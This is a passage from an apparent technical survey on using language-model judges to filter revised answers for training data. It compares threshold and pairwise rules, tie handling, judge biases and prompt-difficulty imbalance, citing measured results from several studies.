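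A translation model trained only on clear pairs often strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations. Its reward differences for such pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. After training with ties under Rao and Kupper's model, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. A score-difference rule that used the first model's rewards would keep many equal revisions even with a large δ. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports the same fault in ordinary Bradley–Terry training and uses a tie-aware loss to correct it. Finding suitable data may be harder than choosing a formula. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no preference dataset with ties labelled by people, because collecting one is slow and expensive.

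### Winners without a visible difference

A judge may not declare ties even when it is allowed to. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose 29 pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order and also scored each answer separately 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so scoring each answer once could not have detected gaps that small.

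The prompt allowed "tie" as a verdict, but it was the most common verdict on none of the 29 pairs for GPT-4o mini and on only three for GPT-4.1 mini. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. This instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. Eight pairs per judge had a rate above 20%, and the highest rate was 56%.

Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging exaggerates differences that barely exist. This is plausible for the unstable pairs, but each judge also gave the same verdict all 50 times on more than a third of the pairs. Those verdicts could reflect order bias, or a real preference that the ten-point scale was too coarse to record. We can't tell which from the paper, because it uses the label "A" both for one model's answer and for whichever answer came first.

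Repeating the comparison can reveal ties that the judge doesn't report. Suppose the judge has no order bias, its judgments are independent, and the filter keeps a revision only if it wins at least four of five comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the filter would keep 59% of revisions that are better by 1, 19% of equal ones and 2% of those worse by 1. A single judgment would keep 73%, 50% and 27%. Repeating takes five times as many judgments, so it makes sense to repeat only the comparisons that look close.

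In newer measurements, much of the instability lies at the boundary between a tie and a win. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts in both orders and averaged the verdicts. Repeating the comparison, with temperature set to zero, changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Only 2.0% switched from one winner to the other, while the rest moved into or out of a tie. How a filter handles ties therefore also affects how much its training set would change between runs.

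The instructions can greatly change how many verdicts are ties. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and removed several other instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The verdicts also became more repeatable, with only 5.6% changing on a second run. Yorke had no answer key for most of the prompts, so it isn't clear whether the extra ties were correct. A filter that drops tied prompts would have discarded another 25% of all prompts because of this change in instructions alone.

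### Instructions that create ties

Developers often tell a judge to ignore features that might bias it, such as length or formatting. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested how well this works for citations. GPT-5.5 was strongly biased towards them. When two answers had the same content but only one displayed its sources, it chose that one 85.8% of the time on questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several facts.

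The researchers then built two harder sets of 100 pairs, in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion and the weaker one displayed citations. In the near-equal set, the weaker answer was only a little less specific, and at least one of two human annotators called 96% of the pairs a tie. In the other set, the weaker answer omitted or weakened a necessary step in its supporting evidence, and both annotators preferred the fuller answer in 91 pairs. The judges saw the pairs under instructions of increasing strictness:

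| Judge | Near-equal pairs, weaker cited answer wins: no warning | Near-equal pairs, weaker cited answer wins: mild warning | Real gaps, fuller answer wins: no warning | Real gaps, fuller answer wins: mild warning | Real gaps, fuller answer wins: correctness first | Real gaps, fuller answer wins: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 0% | 100% | 97.5% | 71.5% | 11% |
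| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 24.5% | 0% | 99.5% | 96.5% | 79% | 15% |

A mild warning not to prefer an answer merely because it appears to cite sources stopped the judge from choosing the weaker answer in any near-equal pair, and barely worsened its verdicts on pairs with a real difference in quality. Stricter wording had no further benefit on this measure and turned many correct verdicts into ties.

The collapse under the strictest instruction is partly due to how that prompt defined a tie. It told the judge to declare one when two correct answers differed only in features such as citations, length or "support-chain detail", even though the annotators had valued support-chain detail. The judges were mostly following this instruction. The "correctness first" column is more worrying, because that prompt explicitly allowed the judge to break ties by how complete the support was, and Claude Sonnet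 4.6 still declared a tie in 28.5% of comparisons.

In another test, on 50 pairs of financial calculations, that permission made a large difference. Claude chose the fuller answer 91% of the time under a reworded version of the "correctness first" prompt, but declared a tie every time when the prompt required one whenever the final answers matched.

Testing the judges on pairs with a plainly wrong answer would not have revealed the problem, because their accuracy on those pairs stayed at 93% or higher. Zhao, Wang and Chen recovered most of the lost verdicts with a two-step method. The first call reduced both answers to a fixed record of their claims, reasoning and missing support, without the citations, and the second compared the records. The judges then chose the fuller answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons, at more than five times the cost of one call. Some of the judging may have happened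 in the first step, because noting what support is missing already provides a good deal of evidence about which answer is better.

For a revision filter, a tie instruction must still let the judge prefer an answer for the qualities the reviser was trying to improve. If the critique asks for a missing step, the judge must be able to favour the revision for adding it, even when both answers reach the same conclusion. It helps to name those qualities in the instruction, alongside the features to ignore. A developer can test the wording on pairs that differ only cosmetically and on pairs in which one answer lacks a single necessary step. With a good instruction, the judge declares ties only on the cosmetic pairs.

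## Which form of judging is more accurate on revisions

A judge's score can be wrong because of the prompt or because of the answer. The judge might score every answer about law too generously, or it might overlook a false date in one answer. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels the first kind of error but not the second, so which form of judging is more accurate depends partly on which error is larger.

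### Shared errors and separate errors

Suppose a judge's score is the answer's true quality plus two errors:

s(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x) + e(x, y)

The offset c(x) depends on the prompt, so both answers share it, while e(x, y) is the error specific to one answer. Let B be the variance of c and E the variance of e, and assume that all the errors are independent. The threshold rule uses one score, so its error variance is B + E. The score-difference rule cancels c(x) but keeps the separate errors of both answers, so its error variance is 2E. The difference is therefore less noisy when B > E.

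The table keeps E at 0.5 and varies B. The last two columns assume normally distributed errors and a margin δ of zero.

| B | Error variance, one score | Error variance, difference | Chance of rejecting a revision 1 point above τ | Chance of rejecting a revision 1 point better than its original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 24% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10% | 16% |

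Revisions probably have a larger B, relative to E, than unrelated answers do. If the original and the revision share four of their five paragraphs, a judge who misreads one of the shared paragraphs makes much the same mistake in both scores, and the mistake cancels when the scores are compared.

Score differences can contain less error than single scores and still be a less reliable measurement, because a light edit changes quality very little. Take B = 1 and E = 0.5, and suppose that true level has a variance of 4 across revisions while true gain has a variance of 0.5. Real differences in level then make up 73% of the variation in single scores (4 ÷ 5.5), while real gains make up 33% of the variation in score differences (0.5 ÷ 1.5). Even when gain is measured precisely, it doesn't establish the revision's level.

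A developer can estimate B and E by having people score the original and revised answers for a sample of prompts, then subtracting their scores from the judge's to get the judge's errors. The covariance between the errors on the original and revised answers estimates B, and the variance of the errors minus that covariance estimates E.

Without such labels, the data are easy to misread. In Landesberg's main benchmark, with four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts and 26% was between answers to the same prompt. These figures aren't B and E, because some prompts really get better answers than others. The variance in the reference labels was split even more unevenly, at 81% and 19%.

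The published correlations allow a rough estimate of B and E. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. If we count the variation in scores that the labels can't predict as error, B is about half of the score variance and E is between a quarter and a third. A score difference was therefore less noisy than a single score. But the labels accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores overall and only 7% within prompts, so GPT-5 still judged the quality of an answer more accurately than the difference in quality between two answers to the same prompt.

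### What changes when a judge sees both answers

The model above describes two separate scores. A judge who reads both answers together doesn't have to score each one and subtract, so the pairwise rule's error can be larger or smaller than 2E.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with people. In each of seven experiments, 100 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site either estimated quantities one at a time or said which of two was larger. The researchers then turned the separate estimates into comparisons and counted how often each method got the order wrong, with a tie counting as half an error. Five of the tasks had known answers:

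| Task | Wrong order, direct comparison | Wrong order, separate estimates | Median time, comparison | Median time, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

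Direct comparison was faster and more accurate every time. The results suggest that people don't compare two things by first estimating a number for each. If they did, comparing them directly would be no more accurate than putting the two estimates in order.

A comparison gives less information than a score, so Shah and colleagues also asked when comparison is still more accurate. They considered n judgments spread evenly over d items. If each score has noise variance σ², the best achievable average squared error is dσ² ÷ n. For comparisons, they proved upper and lower bounds on the error that also shrink in proportion to 1/n but depend on the noise of a comparison. Collecting more judgments therefore doesn't change which method is better, and comparison is more accurate if its noise is low enough. The bounds are too loose to give a usable cutoff, because they guarantee that comparison is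 more accurate only if the standard deviation of its noise is below about a ninth of that of scoring.

In experiments with five workers per method, comparisons recovered the distances between cities with about half the squared error of direct estimates (0.168 versus 0.330). Comparisons had only a small advantage per judgment for spelling mistakes. Direct estimates recovered those counts slightly better (0.350 versus 0.358), but comparisons still put the paragraphs in a better order.

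### Evidence in favour of comparison

The result seems to carry over to language models when the two answers differ in ordinary ways. On the 7,000 pairs described earlier, where comparison removed nearly all of GPT-5's ties, Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieved. A random pick would score 0% and a perfect judge 100%. Recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with comparison.

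Most of that improvement came from deciding pairs whose scores were tied. On the pairs each method decided, agreement with the reference labels rose much less, from 75.2% to 81.1%. The accuracy of comparison rose from 66.3% on pairs with narrow gaps to 94.1% on pairs with wide ones. 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall figures for recovery.

Comparison lost its advantage when judges chose among four answers. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain with scores and 68.6% by comparing every pair. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons. A filter with one revision chooses between two texts, so the larger experiment is the better match. The four-answer test also covered just 40 prompts for GPT-5. The same model's scores had recovered only 21.0% on the full 5,000, so the result from 40 prompts is weak evidence.

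*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 scenarios, each with a long conversation, a request and two answers. One answer uses the user's history properly, and the other contains a single error, such as recommending an online-only course after the user has agreed to attend some classes in person. The answers are otherwise meant to be equally complete, specific and well written. Five language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 and also compared the two answers in both orders.

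The models scored the correct answer higher in 63.0% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 35.9%. When comparing the two answers directly, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time, and their choice stayed the same in 90.5% of pairs when the order was swapped. The 26-point gap is less decisive than it looks because it counts every tie as a mistake, and the models scored the flawed answer higher in only about 1% of pairs.

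For a filter, this changes the picture. Suppose the revision is sometimes the proper answer and sometimes the flawed one. The published rates imply the following:

| Rule | Keeps the revision if it is the proper answer | Keeps the revision if it is the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score-difference rule, ties rejected | 63% | 1% |
| Score-difference rule, ties kept | 99% | 37% |
| Pairwise rule, random order | 89% | 11% |
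| Both-orders rule | 84% | 6% |

A developer who wants as many improvements as possible would compare the two answers side by side, while one who mainly wants to avoid bad replacements might do better with separate scores and a strict rule on ties. Liu and colleagues caution that seeing both answers together reveals what differs between them, so the 89.0% figure for comparison doesn't show that these models could tell whether one answer, read alone, uses the history properly.

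Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives comparison its most favourable result. The measure is reliability, the share of the variation in AI systems' average results that reflects differences between the systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it can't rise above a ceiling:

ceiling = S ÷ (S + J)

S is the variance between systems, and J is the variance caused by judges disagreeing about which systems are better. Adding questions reduces other errors but not J. When nine judges scored answers on a common rubric, the ceilings on four sets of questions ranged from 0.600 to 0.792. When four judges compared each system with a fixed baseline in balanced order, the ceiling was 0.986.

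That estimate comes from only 11 systems, and its 95% interval is 0.934 to 1.000. Scoring also improves with better judges and instructions. With six current judges, the ceilings for scoring rose to between 0.798 and 0.929. On one benchmark, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when scoring used the benchmark's own instructions, a ten-point scale and some reference answers.

Judges can agree on the same mistake, so reliable judgments aren't necessarily accurate, either. The comparisons also had the first-position advantage mentioned earlier, which averaged 8.6 points. Anand found it reached 25 points for one system.

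### When the visible difference misleads

One argument against comparison is that a judge who sees two answers looks for differences between them. If both explain a tax rule correctly, the judge can't use correctness to choose and may instead favor the answer with headings, a more confident tone or an extra paragraph. These features would hardly affect the score of either answer if the judge read it alone.

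*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment very similar to a revision filter. A model rewrote answers that obeyed a set of formatting rules, making them more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without breaking the rules. Four judges then assessed how well each version followed the rules, after a program had already checked that they did. When the judges scored the versions separately, the scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the versions directly, they declared ties in only 2% to 7% of pairs and tended to prefer the rewrites, although the prompt had told them to ignore length and to choose a tie if both answers were equally good.

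In a second experiment, the researchers recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly and 9% when it scored them separately. Larger judges did not flip less often under comparison, with a rate of 38% for Llama 3.3 70B and 33% for Llama 3.2 3B.

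Some flips may not be errors, because these answers had no answer key and a clearer, more confident rewrite may be better. The scores may also have been stable partly because they were coarse. In a third test, where the right choice was known, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all its formatting rules with one that broke some of them. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparison, especially when it broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of separate scores barely changed. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) also reports that added verbosity had little effect on single-answer scores, while factual errors lowered them sharply.

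*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the same judges on ordinary and deceptive pairs. The ordinary pairs were chatbot answers from the RewardBench benchmark. The deceptive pairs came from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the answer that people preferred.

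| Judge | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Deceptive pairs, separate scores | Deceptive pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.9 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Comparison was more accurate than scoring on every ordinary set but less accurate on every deceptive one. The scores were averages over the judge's probabilities, which avoids most ties, so coarse scores can't explain the whole advantage on ordinary pairs. Comparison's disadvantage on deceptive pairs shrank from 16 points with the weakest judge to 2 with the strongest. These models are old, and the trend suggests the disadvantage might be smaller with a current judge.

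In one deceptive pair, the prompt requests an example of artificial intelligence. The worse answer lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and fraud detection. The better one follows the instruction and describes a single example, a robotic vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two and chose the list, giving its breadth as the reason. A reviser asked to make an answer more complete could easily make the same mistake of giving several examples when one was requested, and a pairwise filter might then keep the revision.

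Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the answer the judge chose. Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge analyse each answer separately and then compare the two using those analyses. It raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, about the same as separate scoring, but lowered its accuracy on a different set of ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. PrePair takes three calls for an isolated pair.

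### A reviser's habits

Revisions are especially exposed to this problem because one reviser tends to make the same surface changes every time. It may add a caveat to each claim, or turn paragraphs into bulleted lists. Let g be the extra pull of such a change on a judge who sees both answers, on the Bradley–Terry scale:

P(revision preferred) = σ(Δ + g)

The pull toward the revision has the same effect as always putting the revision in the position the judge favours, except that swapping the answers can't remove it. If a judge had no order bias and the filter used the both-orders rule, a pull of g = 1 would mean that the filter would keep only 3.1 revisions that are better by 1 for every one that is worse by 1, compared with 7.4 without the pull.

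Bias can also work against the revision. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text and cost far less than an ordinary language model. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A judge might therefore reject a revision that adds sympathy to a correct answer.

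Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased in these tests and hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. That is better than several of the judges described earlier, perhaps because these models wrote a short explanation before deciding. But the judges compared answers in all the tests, so the results don't show whether they would have been swayed by the change of tone if they had scored each answer separately.

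Calibrating the threshold can partly correct for a reviser's habits. If polish adds half a point to every revision's score, a τ calibrated on labelled revisions will also be half a point higher, so the decisions will be the same as without the polish. This works only if the effect is similar across revisions. The pairwise rule needs its own correction, such as requiring log-odds above g, and estimating g requires labels showing which answer is actually better.

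### Judges that know which answer is the revision

A judge may also favour a revision because it knows the answer has been revised. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls this refinement-aware bias and defines it as judging an answer differently depending on whether it is original, refined or shown with its revision history. The term comes from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which introduced a set of bias tests called CALM. In the test for this bias, a model polished an earlier answer to make it "better and more complete", and a judge scored answers from 1 to 10, guided by a good reference answer.

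A higher score for the polished answer wouldn't prove bias, since polishing may have improved it. The clean test is to score identical text with and without telling the judge that it is a revision. In 2024 the survey described research on this question as limited, and it still seems to be. Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of CALM's twelve tests but left out the one for this bias, because typed decision models don't write answers that they could refine.

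The closest newer evidence concerns labels for age. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which one answer was labeled "new" (2025) and the other "old" (1950). Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on requests for simple explanations and by 16 on creative writing. For Gemini, the shifts were 16 and 4 points. The judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same preference for "new" answers across a wider set of judges, which rarely acknowledged it.

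A date of 1950 is a much stranger cue than the word "revised", so the size of the effect may not be the same for both. If it were, a shift of 30 points would mean an equally good revision won about 65% of the time with the label. Reading the judge's explanations would probably not expose the problem. It is safer to name the answers A and B, leave out the critique, and remove phrases such as "here is the improved version" before judging. The threshold rule needs the same precautions, because a critique in the prompt would also reveal to the judge that the answer is a revision.

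### Training a judge in either format

A developer can train either a pairwise or a pointwise judge on the same data. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both on the same 22,000 pairs of better and worse answers, using reinforcement learning to reward correct judgments reached after written reasoning. The pairwise judge saw each pair in both orders, and the consistency reward gave it credit only if it was right both times. The pointwise judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other and received credit if the better answer got the higher score.

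Training made the 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge more accurate on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It judged 60.0% of pairs correctly in both presentation orders, up from 48.6% before training.

Whitehouse and colleagues describe the pointwise judge as consistent by design, and the order of the answers indeed can't affect it, because it scores each answer separately. However, as with the judge that Song and colleagues trained, its reward depends only on how it ranks two answers to the same prompt, so the training doesn't give a threshold a zero point that is common to all prompts.

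The training pairs also differ from most revisions. For ordinary chat prompts, the worse answer was a response to a distorted version of the instruction, and for mathematics it was a wrong solution. Such pairs give a judge few examples of two answers that share most of their text. Labelled pairs of originals and revisions would be better training data, particularly pairs in which the revision reads more smoothly but introduces a mistake.

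### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies treat ties. Most tied scores in Landesberg's test hid a real difference, whereas a tie was the correct answer in the equal-quality test by Tripathi and colleagues. A coarse scale keeps a judge from detecting small improvements, but it also keeps the judge from rewarding a change of tone. If a third of a pipeline's revisions are only cosmetic, it is useful for scores to tie on those revisions, where a pairwise judge's forced choices mostly reflect style.

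The answers' surface features explain much of the rest. Comparison did well in *PERSEVALBENCH*, which matched the style of the two answers, and on ordinary chatbot pairs, where the better answer often looks better too. It did badly when someone had deliberately made the worse answer more attractive. Revisions fall between these cases. A good reviser may fix an error and improve the presentation together, so the better answer also looks better. But failed revisions usually get the same polish as successful ones, so the polish doesn't help the judge tell them apart and still pushes it to accept them all.

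Which form is more accurate also depends on the task. Separate scores seem safest for requirements that a judge can check in one answer, such as whether it has three paragraphs or gives the single example requested. Comparison helps more when quality is a matter of degree, as with clarity, or when the original reveals an omission in the revision. A judge reading a revised contract summary alone may not notice that it no longer mentions the cancellation fee, but probably will with the original beside it.

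The choice of judge can matter more than whether it scores answers separately or compares them. In a test on 500 prompts with four answers each, Landesberg found that separate scores recovered 69.4% of the possible gain with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-5's scores and its comparisons.

Of these comparisons, only the one by Tripathi and colleagues used rewritten answers, and those rewrites were meant to change only the style. The others used answers written independently or built to contain a chosen error. A developer therefore has to test both formats on labelled pairs from their own pipeline. The pairs should include failed revisions that are as polished as the reviser's usual output, and it is worth counting the good revisions each format rejects separately from the bad ones it accepts.

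## What each rule puts into the training set

The two rules would produce different training sets even if the judge never made a mistake. The threshold rule keeps revisions that reach a fixed score, while the pairwise rule keeps revisions that improve on the original. They can disagree about the same revision because some prompts get good answers on almost any attempt and others rarely do.

### Level and gain

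Write the true quality of an answer as a sum:

q(x, y) = u(x) + v(x, y)

The prompt effect, u(x), is the average quality of the model's answers to prompt x. The answer effect, v(x, y), is how far one answer lies above or below that average. With error-free judging, the pairwise rule keeps a revision when q(x, y₁) > q(x, y₀). Both sides contain u(x), so it cancels:

v(x, y₁) > v(x, y₀)

The threshold rule keeps a revision when u(x) + v(x, y₁) ≥ τ, which is the same as:

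v(x, y₁) ≥ τ − u(x)

With τ = 7, a revision for an easy prompt with u = 8 passes even if it is a point worse than the model's usual answer. For a hard prompt with u = 4, a revision has to be three points better than usual to pass. The offset c(x) had a similar effect, but it was an error in the judge's scores that calibration could reduce. The prompt effect is a real difference in quality, so a better judge doesn't remove it.

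In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores is between prompts, so a threshold on those scores would mostly select among prompts rather than among answers to the same prompt.

Any revision falls into one of four cases:

| | Revision reaches τ | Revision falls short of τ |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than the original** | Both rules keep it | Only the pairwise rule keeps it |
| **Not better than the original** | Only the threshold rule keeps it | Both rules reject it |

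The rules give different results when a revision is better than the original but still poor, or good but no better than the original. The second case can be very common for a strong model. In Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, with the answer key as the judge, a threshold of 1 would keep 2,884 of the 3,270 revisions, but 2,762 of those revise an answer that was already correct. A rule that required a gain would keep only the other 122. Every revision in both sets is correct, so the sets differ only in size and in the prompts they contain.

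### Six prompts under each rule

On a graded scale, the kept revisions can also differ in quality. Suppose a model has answered and revised six prompts, τ is 7, and the pairwise rule rejects ties.

| Prompt | Original | Revision | Gain | Pairwise rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | +1 | Keep | Keep |
| B | 9 | 8 | −1 | Reject | Keep |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0 | Reject | Keep |
| D | 3 | 6 | +3 | Keep | Reject |
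| E | 4 | 3 | −1 | Reject | Reject |
| F | 6 | 7 | +1 | Keep | Keep |

The composition of the training set also depends on the fallback:

| Training set | Prompts covered | Mean level | Mean gain over the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All originals | 6 | 6.33 | 0 |
| All revisions | 6 | 6.83 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rule, drop rejected prompts | 3 | 7.33 | 1.67 |
| Threshold rule, drop rejected prompts | 4 | 8.00 | 0.25 |
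| Both rules required, drop rejected prompts | 2 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise rule, fall back to the original | 6 | 7.17 | 0.83 |
| Threshold rule, fall back to the original | 6 | 6.50 | 0.17 |

The threshold rule's mean of 8.00 is higher mostly because of which prompts it keeps, since the originals for those four prompts already averaged 7.75. Means are only comparable between sets that cover the same prompts. Among the four sets that cover all six, the pairwise rule with the original as fallback does best. It takes the better answer every time, so no other way of choosing one answer per prompt from these twelve could beat it. The threshold rule with the same fallback does worse than no filter because it replaces D's mediocre revision with an original that scored 3.

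B and D are the worrying cases. The threshold rule accepts B, where revision made a very good answer worse but left its score at 7 or above. The pairwise rule accepts D, where revision doubled the answer's score but the answer still isn't good.

If the model being trained wrote the originals, D is probably the less harmful of the two. The original shows roughly what the model would write without further training, and D's revision is better than that while B's is worse. But a single original is a noisy estimate. B's 9 may have been a lucky attempt by a model that usually scores 7 on that prompt, in which case an 8 would still be better than its usual output. Averaging the scores of several originals would give a less noisy baseline.

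That argument fails when a stronger model will train on the data, because D's revision may be worse than what the stronger model already writes. It is also weak where training on a poor answer harms the model's answers to other prompts. If D's revision is well organised but confidently states an incorrect drug dose, the model may learn to state doses without checking them. A developer who can't accept that needs a minimum score, however much the revision improves on the original.

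### Which prompts remain

When a filter drops rejected prompts, each prompt's share of the training set depends on how often its revisions pass. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, write out the distribution for a model that trains on its own answers after a threshold filter. In the notation used here:

p′(x, y) = p(x) × π(y | x) × 1[s(x, y) ≥ τ] ÷ Z

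Here p(x) is how often prompt x occurs, π(y | x) is the chance that the model writes y, the bracketed term is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and Z is the overall acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues model fresh answers, but the formula also covers revisions if π is the chance that the whole process of answering, criticising and rewriting produces y. Adding up over all possible answers gives the share of each prompt:

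p′(x) = p(x) × α(x) ÷ Z

α(x) is the acceptance rate for that prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with an acceptance rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a rate of 10%. The filtered set is then 90% easy and 10% hard.

With unlimited data this would do no harm, because even the rarest prompts would supply enough accepted answers to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore work out a guarantee for a finite set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's expected score is at least:

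τ × (1 − (Z ÷ α_min) × √(2 ln(|Π| ÷ δ) ÷ n))

n is the number of accepted examples, |Π| is the number of candidate models that training could select, and α_min is the lowest acceptance rate of any prompt. The guarantee weakens as Z ÷ α_min grows, and in the example this ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. Since the formula is only a lower bound, a weak guarantee doesn't prove that the model will do badly.

Trying again on failed prompts reduces the imbalance. If the pipeline makes up to m independent attempts and keeps the first that passes, the chance of keeping something for a prompt rises from α to 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ:

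| Attempts per prompt | Hard prompts kept | Hard prompts as a share of the set | Z ÷ α_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 34% | 26% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 57% | 36% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 81% | 45% | 1.1 |

The improvement depends on keeping only one answer per prompt. If the pipeline made 16 attempts and kept every success, easy prompts would still supply about 90% of the examples.

*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loss in models that reason about images. In each of five rounds, the researchers had a model answer 7,980 math problems several times each, then trained on every correct answer. The problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the kept answers and the hardest supplied almost none. In later rounds, problems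 the model always solved made up a growing share of the training set, while the share from problems it solved a quarter of the time shrank.

Rebalancing helped a little. For Qwen2-VL-7B with eight attempts per problem, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 31.18 before training to 40.98 after five rounds of the plain filter. Capping each problem at four correct answers raised the final score to 41.78, making extra attempts at the harder problems raised it to 42.47, and repeating correct answers until every solved problem appeared equally often raised it to 42.78. The lost problems therefore lowered this model's final score by about two points, compared with the nearly ten it gained from training on filtered answers. These were fresh answers, not revisions, but a filter on revisions would favour easy prompts for the same reason.

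Repetition can't recover problems for which no sampled answer was correct. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples more answers for these problems and keeps resampling those that still have no correct answer.

Repeated attempts are much riskier when a fallible judge replaces an answer key. The judge in the earlier calibration example kept 72% of good revisions and 29% of bad ones at τ = 8. If only 10% of the revisions for a hard prompt are good, and those rates hold, 22% of the accepted revisions will be good. More attempts would fill the gap in the training set mostly with bad revisions that the judge accepted.

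Some developers drop hard prompts deliberately. In its first stage of fine-tuning, *EmbodiedMind* (2026) excludes tasks on which every attempt failed, to avoid training on faulty solutions and on tasks far beyond the model's ability. It also limits the number of tasks that the model always solves. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents a method for making a model's repeated attempts more varied. Removing incorrect solutions from the training data barely changed the share of held-out problems that the model solved at least once in several tries. But the filter also removed some tasks, and each version was trained only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing bad solutions from that of losing tasks.

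A filter also can't add difficulty that the prompts lack. *PIKA* (2025) reports a test on Magpie-Pro, a synthetic dataset with prompts that language-model judges rated much easier than PIKA's own. The 30,000 Magpie-Pro examples with the highest reward-model scores had an average difficulty of 3.01, compared with 7.39 for 30,000 PIKA examples. The model trained on the Magpie-Pro examples scored 20.86 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the one trained on the PIKA examples scored 32.82.

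A developer can check for lost prompts without rating their difficulty. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) uses the untrained model to turn each example into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters, and compares the mix of clusters before and after selection. Random subsets stayed closer to the full data than any others, including those chosen for difficulty, in every setting. A random subset of the same size is therefore a good baseline for measuring how much a revision filter has distorted the mix of prompts.

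### Weak originals and hard prompts

The pairwise rule should instead overrepresent prompts with weak originals, because a weak answer is easier to beat. If w(x) is the chance that a revision beats its original on prompt x, that prompt's share of the kept revisions is p(x) × w(x) ÷ W, where W is the average of w over all prompts.

Results from an older system support this. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization*, trained a reviser on prompts for which GPT-4 had ranked seven responses from best to worst. According to a reward model, revision usually raised the scores of weak originals and sometimes lowered those of strong ones. The share of changed responses that improved was high for the two lowest ranks and fell steeply towards the top. Some of this would happen with any reviser, since the lowest-scoring responses have little room to get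 worse.

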